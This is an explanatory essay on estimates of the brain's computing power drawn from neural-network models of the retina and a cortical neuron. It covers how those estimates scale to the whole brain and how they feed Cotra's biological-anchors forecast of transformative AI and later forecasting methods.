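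Carlsmith was also struck by how far these figures are from Moravec's estimate. Moravec allowed 1,000 calculations per second for each ganglion cell, whereas the two networks use 1e7 and 1e8 FLOP/s. Moravec left out many of the retina's abilities, but Carlsmith found it somewhat surprising that including them should take ten thousand or a hundred thousand times as much computation. He suggested that part of the gap comes from the difference between performing a visual task and reproducing a spike train. He also cites an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar that lies between the two. Sarpeshkar assumed at least one multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second, which gives at least 1e10 FLOP/s for the whole retina. Carlsmith noted that Sarpeshkar gave little justification for this assumption.

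Carlsmith also made a comparison with image classifiers. EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, and needs roughly 1e9 FLOP for each colour image of 260 by 260 pixels. At ten images a second it would use 1e10 FLOP/s, half as much as the retina network. It probably does some of the retina's work, such as finding edges, and much that the retina does not do.

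This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two networks run at different speeds. The retina network takes in 40 frames of 50 by 50 squares, or 100,000 numbers, on each pass and uses 2e8 FLOP to process them. EfficientNet-B2 takes in about 200,000 numbers and uses 1e9 FLOP, so it needs more computation per pass. The retina network uses more per second only because it makes 100 passes a second rather than ten, which it needs to do to predict when a ganglion cell fires to within 10 milliseconds. It matters more whether the brain needs the retina's signals at that precision, and we can't learn that from EfficientNet-B2.

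### A cortical neuron, modelled twice

Carlsmith saw a possible pattern in how much computation deep networks use to imitate neurons. His other example came from David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, who trained a convolutional network to reproduce a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Their network had about 10 million weights. With two operations per weight and a thousand steps a second, it would use about 2e10 FLOP/s, as much for one neuron as Baccus's network uses for a patch of retina. Carlsmith thought such networks might be revealing complexity that simpler models miss, or might just be larger than necessary, and he called for experiments that emphasised efficiency.

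In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind on the same data. Their model keeps a small set of internal variables, each fading at its own rate, and updates them every millisecond with a small neural network. With about 53,000 weights, it reached the accuracy that Beniaguev and his colleagues had treated as good enough. A second version, which first adds up the inputs that arrive on the same stretch of dendrite, needed about 8,000. By the same rough arithmetic, the two versions use about 1e8 and 2e7 FLOP/s. The estimated computation for this one neuron therefore fell by a factor of 200 with the first version and more than 1,000 with the second, with no loss of accuracy by that standard.

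Spieler and colleagues modelled a simulated neuron, so they had clean data, which retina researchers do not. The version that needed the least computation also relied on knowing which inputs were neighbours on the dendrite, and it was less accurate when they ignored that layout. How much detail a neuron needs within a larger circuit is a separate question. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of these model neurons to vary each neuron's complexity independently of its connections.

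Nobody has shown that a retina model can shrink by as much. But the convolutional network lacks both of the features that let the cortical model use so little computation, a memory that carries over between steps and some knowledge of the cell's structure. Instead, it processes 400 milliseconds of video from scratch every 10 milliseconds. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that his networks could probably be simpler if he added some of the nonlinear mechanisms found in real cells, though he would not include all of them.

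## Can a figure for the retina be scaled up to the brain, and what did forecasts make of it?

Carlsmith had three estimates for the retina: Moravec's 1e9 calculations per second, 1e13 FLOP/s from the convolutional network and 1e14 FLOP/s from the recurrent one. He multiplied each by a scaling factor, the ratio of the brain to the retina on some physical measure, and tried five measures:

| Measure | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec | From the convolutional network | From the recurrent network |
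|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
| Full range | 1e3 to 1e6 | 1e12 to 1e15 | 1e16 to 1e19 | 1e17 to 1e20 |

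In the row for neurons, the brain's count is about 1e11. The retina has about 1e8 signalling cells with the photoreceptors and tens of millions without them, so the brain has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Multiplying the convolutional network's 1e13 FLOP/s by these factors gives 1e16 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

The choice of measure used to scale the retina figure up to the brain can alone change the answer a thousandfold. Scaling the convolutional network's figure by neurons or energy gives a result within Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, but scaling it by synapses gives one at least ten times the top of that range.

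### Which ratio is the right one?

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he scaled his figure for the retina up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations per second for the brain. For his 1998 book he switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He took the brain to be 100,000 times the retina's size, which raised his estimate to 100 trillion.

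In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has since written about simulating whole brains, argued that retinal and brain tissue are too different to compare by volume. The retina has to be flat to work, which increases the distances between its cells, while the cortex seems to be a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power. Sandberg preferred to count neurons, and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten to a hundred times too small. This looks like a mistake, because counting neurons gives 1e12 to 1e13, which would make Moravec's 1e14 too large.

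Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons or one twice as large with the same materials and energy. He therefore expected evolution to maximise computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He also checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power in that estimate, and Moravec thought Kasparov's brain might plausibly be one thirtieth efficient at chess. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so the check adds little support to the estimate.

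Part of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the retina's weight. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams. Sarpeshkar multiplied an area of 2,500 square millimetres by a thickness of 160 micrometres and got 0.4 grams. At 0.02 grams, a retina of that area would be only 8 micrometres thick, roughly the width of a single cell, and one of half the area would be only 16. Sarpeshkar's figure must be much closer, and it puts the ratio for mass and volume near 4,000, the same as for energy use and within the range for neurons. The ratio for synapses is the outlier, though the other measures are not fully independent, since three of them depend on Sarpeshkar's dimensions.

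There are reasons to distrust the synapse ratio. It depends on a count of about a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith did not know where Sarpeshkar got that number. If the count is right, the convolutional network's figure comes to 10,000 FLOP/s per retinal synapse. Carlsmith's mechanistic method allows at most 100 FLOP/s for a brain synapse, which receives about one spike a second or fewer. Many retinal cells release their chemical signals continuously, so their synapses may be busier. Without the synapse ratio and the ratio based on Moravec's low estimate of the retina's weight, the convolutional network gives 1e16 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain, and the recurrent network gives 1e17 to 1e18.

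### Is brain tissue harder to model than retina?

Each of these ratios depends on the assumption that modeling the brain takes as much computation per gram, watt or neuron as modeling the retina. The two differ in several ways, not all of which make the brain require more computation.

The effect of connectivity is the easiest to estimate. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that a neuron in the cortex can have tens of thousands of inputs, far more than is usual in the retina. This raises the computation per neuron, but the retina figure is high enough to cover much of the increase. Scaling up the convolutional network by neuron count gives each brain neuron 1e5 to 1e6 FLOP/s. If a neuron has 10,000 synapses and each receives one spike a second, that is 10 to 100 FLOP per spike, which is near the top of the range Carlsmith allowed in his mechanistic estimate. Baccus was less sure whether researchers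 could train such densely connected models as successfully as models of the retina.

Baccus thought recurrence might be the trickiest difference between the retina and the cortex. Signals in the retina mostly flow forward, but regions of the cortex send a great deal of feedback to one another. This feedback might set up oscillations in which the timing of spikes matters to within a millisecond, and a model that averages firing over 10 milliseconds would blur them. Running the whole network every millisecond would take ten times as much computation. But he expected that a model could track timing in some other way, without simulating the detailed biology, so the tenfold increase might not be needed.

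Carlsmith singled out plasticity, the capacity of a circuit to change with experience. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019*, Meister said that researchers had looked for sophisticated learning in the retina, such as the storage of images, and had not found it. The retina networks have fixed weights once trained, so a brain model would need extra computation for learning, and the amount depends on the learning rule. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, roughly doubles the computation of a fixed network. One more elaborate model of synapses, with variables that change at several speeds, might multiply that computation by 2 to 30, but Carlsmith was very unsure of this figure. Chichilnisky told Open Philanthropy that the brain probably differs from the retina in degree rather than in kind. He expected plasticity only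 where it gives an animal some advantage, because it takes a lot of resources and can make a circuit malfunction.

Estimates of how much computation dendrites add vary far more. Some cortical neurons process signals separately in different branches before combining them. Meister thought that two simple model neurons could represent such a cell fairly well, for about twice the computation. Baccus recalled that Bartlett Mel of the University of Southern California had estimated about five units per cell. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas told Carlsmith that accounting for dendrites could conceivably take 10 to 100,000 times as much computation as a simple model neuron. Dendrites in the retina also do some processing, so the retina figure may already include part of this extra computation.

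The retina's specialisation could make a figure scaled up from it either too high or too low for the brain. Moravec suggested that evolution had packed unusually much computation into the retina, because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin enough for light to pass through. In that case, the scaled-up figure would be too high. But he also pointed out that the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, which may have left evolution free to find better designs there. Redundancy is a clearer reason to expect a lower figure. Meister said that the brain uses a great many neurons for each variable it keeps track of, probably because a single neuron would be too unreliable, a problem that software doesn't have.

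### What the retina experts thought

Open Philanthropy asked Baccus whether modelling neurons in the cortex would take about as much computation as modelling neurons in the retina. He answered "maybe". He thought scaling up the retina figure by volume might work, and that the cortex probably performs many similar computations, such as adjusting to changes in the statistics of its inputs.

Meister was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to set an upper limit. He did not think the retina was especially simple, since it has perhaps a hundred types of cell and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. But he had not done the calculation. He thought it seemed roughly right to multiply the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes reach them, which is Carlsmith's mechanistic method. He also expected human-level AI to use methods better suited to silicon, and so to need less computation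 than the retina would suggest.

Chichilnisky called the retina "a very reasonable null hypothesis" for what researchers will need to understand in the brain. He thought that researchers tend to find in the brain what they had found in the retina 20 to 40 years earlier, although he admitted that he was biased as a retina expert. He also said that "the data on the retina aren't in" and would not be for a while.

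All three were open to learning about the brain from the retina, but none endorsed a particular ratio or total. Meister's upper limit also differs from Carlsmith's reading, because Carlsmith thought even 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s might be too low if the brain is more complicated than the retina per neuron or per gram.

### How much weight did Carlsmith give the result?

Carlsmith treated the two networks' figures as weak evidence that the brain needs more computation than his mechanistic range. He was very uncertain how to extend the networks to a whole retina, and he did not want to rely heavily on a few studies he had not examined in depth. He also suspected that the networks used more computation than the retina's task requires.

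He gave slightly more weight to a comparison with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. It starts from the 1e10 FLOP/s that EfficientNet-B2 uses at ten pictures a second. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposed that labelling pictures uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's, and that a fully human-level classifier would need 100 times as much computation:

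1e10 FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s

His low and high cases give a range of 1e13 to 3e17. He called the inputs "very made-up" and doubted whether it makes sense to ask what share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces, a question he compared to "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?"

There is reason to trust this comparison more than the retina estimate, even though the retina estimate starts from a network whose arithmetic and accuracy researchers have measured. A low figure from a system that does useful visual work is some evidence that modest computing power is enough, while a high figure from a retina network shows only that one design needs a lot of computation, and another may do the same job with less. The retina network can make identical predictions with much less computation if its filters are left unmerged. For a whole retina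 that comes to about 3e12 FLOP/s, roughly a third of the figure Carlsmith used. Scaling by neurons then gives 3e15 to 3e16 FLOP/s for the brain, well inside the mechanistic range.

"Weak evidence" therefore fits Carlsmith's reasons, and if anything gives the convolutional network too much weight. The recurrent network still gives a somewhat higher estimate, but mostly because he counted a whole network for each ganglion cell. The retina may still have affected his final probabilities. He gave about a 20% chance that models resembling the brain in certain ways would require between 1e17 and 1e21 FLOP/s, and one of his two main reasons was the large amount of computation used by deep networks that imitate neurons. He proposed that researchers look for the smallest networks that can predict retinal spikes at each level of accuracy, which would test that reason directly.

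### From brain to forecast

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work to forecast when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI: The Biological Anchors Method in a Nutshell*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called Cotra's forecast the most informative he knew on the subject. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set the brain's computing power at a central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s. She then assumed that an AI system with a similar effect would need about 1e16, since researchers' designs in 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain's. The computation required to train it is:

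training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the system uses per second at human speed. H is the horizon, the number of seconds the system must act before its performance can be judged. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and K and α describe how the amount of training data grows with P. Cotra took P to be about a thirtieth of F, or 3e14 parameters. Her median estimate for the training run ranged from 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP, depending mainly on the horizon.

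A higher brain figure, F, therefore increases the computation needed for each second of training and also raises P, so the system needs more data. The following table roughly estimates the effect for α between 0.8 and 1. The delays are calculated with two growth rates for effective computing power, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms. According to blogger Scott Alexander's 2026 reassessment, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten), Cotra expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, while the actual rate was 10.7-fold.

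| Brain figure multiplied by | Training multiplied by | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 to 100 | 3 to 4 years | about 2 years |
| 100 | 4,000 to 10,000 | 6 to 7 years | about 4 years |
| 1,000 | 250,000 to 1 million | 10 to 11 years | 5 to 6 years |
| 10,000 | 16 million to 100 million | 13 to 14 years | 7 to 8 years |

If Cotra had centred her brain estimate on 4e16, the convolutional network's figure when scaled by energy, her forecast would have required roughly 800 to 1,600 times as much training computation. That would have delayed the forecast date by five or six years at her growth rate, or by about three at the actual rate. These delays are simplified, because she also used anchors that do not depend on F, such as the total computation performed by animals' nervous systems over evolution.

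They would also shrink if the AI system reused its weights as heavily as the retina network does. Cotra's ratio implies about 30 FLOP/s per parameter, while a retina network serving ten cells uses about 150,000 FLOP/s per parameter. Such a system would have far fewer parameters for the same F and so need far less data. Cotra set such ratios aside as typical of pure image processing.

### Yudkowsky's objection, and the forecast's record

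Carlsmith had accepted that computing power is a poor guide to timing without the right software. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, went further and, by Alexander's account, considered Cotra's whole method flawed. He distrusted the biological anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculations irrelevant, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but engineers could by 1920. Such a breakthrough would not show up as steady progress in algorithms. Yudkowsky also thought that if existing methods were not going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

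Alexander replies that no such break had occurred by 2026. Existing methods kept improving with more computation, largely as Cotra expected. But her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. So Yudkowsky was right to expect a shorter wait, even though the new approach had not appeared.

Alexander attributes most of Cotra's error to her assumption about algorithmic progress. She assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, relying mainly on one study of image classifiers, and said she had researched this input least. The research group Epoch AI later estimated the improvement at about 200% a year. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the forecast date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

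Alexander takes this as a sign that the anchors were reasonable, or perhaps lucky. But it is not much of a test of the brain figure, because at the actual growth rate a tenfold error in that figure moves the date by only about two years. A forecast of 2030 cannot show whether the brain's computing power is closer to 1e15 or 1e16 FLOP/s, let alone whether Carlsmith read the retina networks correctly.

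Many recent forecasts start from what AI systems can do. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a person would take. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extends the trend in task length. If the length doubles every 170 days, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years.

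Like Cotra, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much effective computing power a given ability requires. Its original model derives this requirement from METR's measurements instead of from the brain. In August 2026 the group added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their work.
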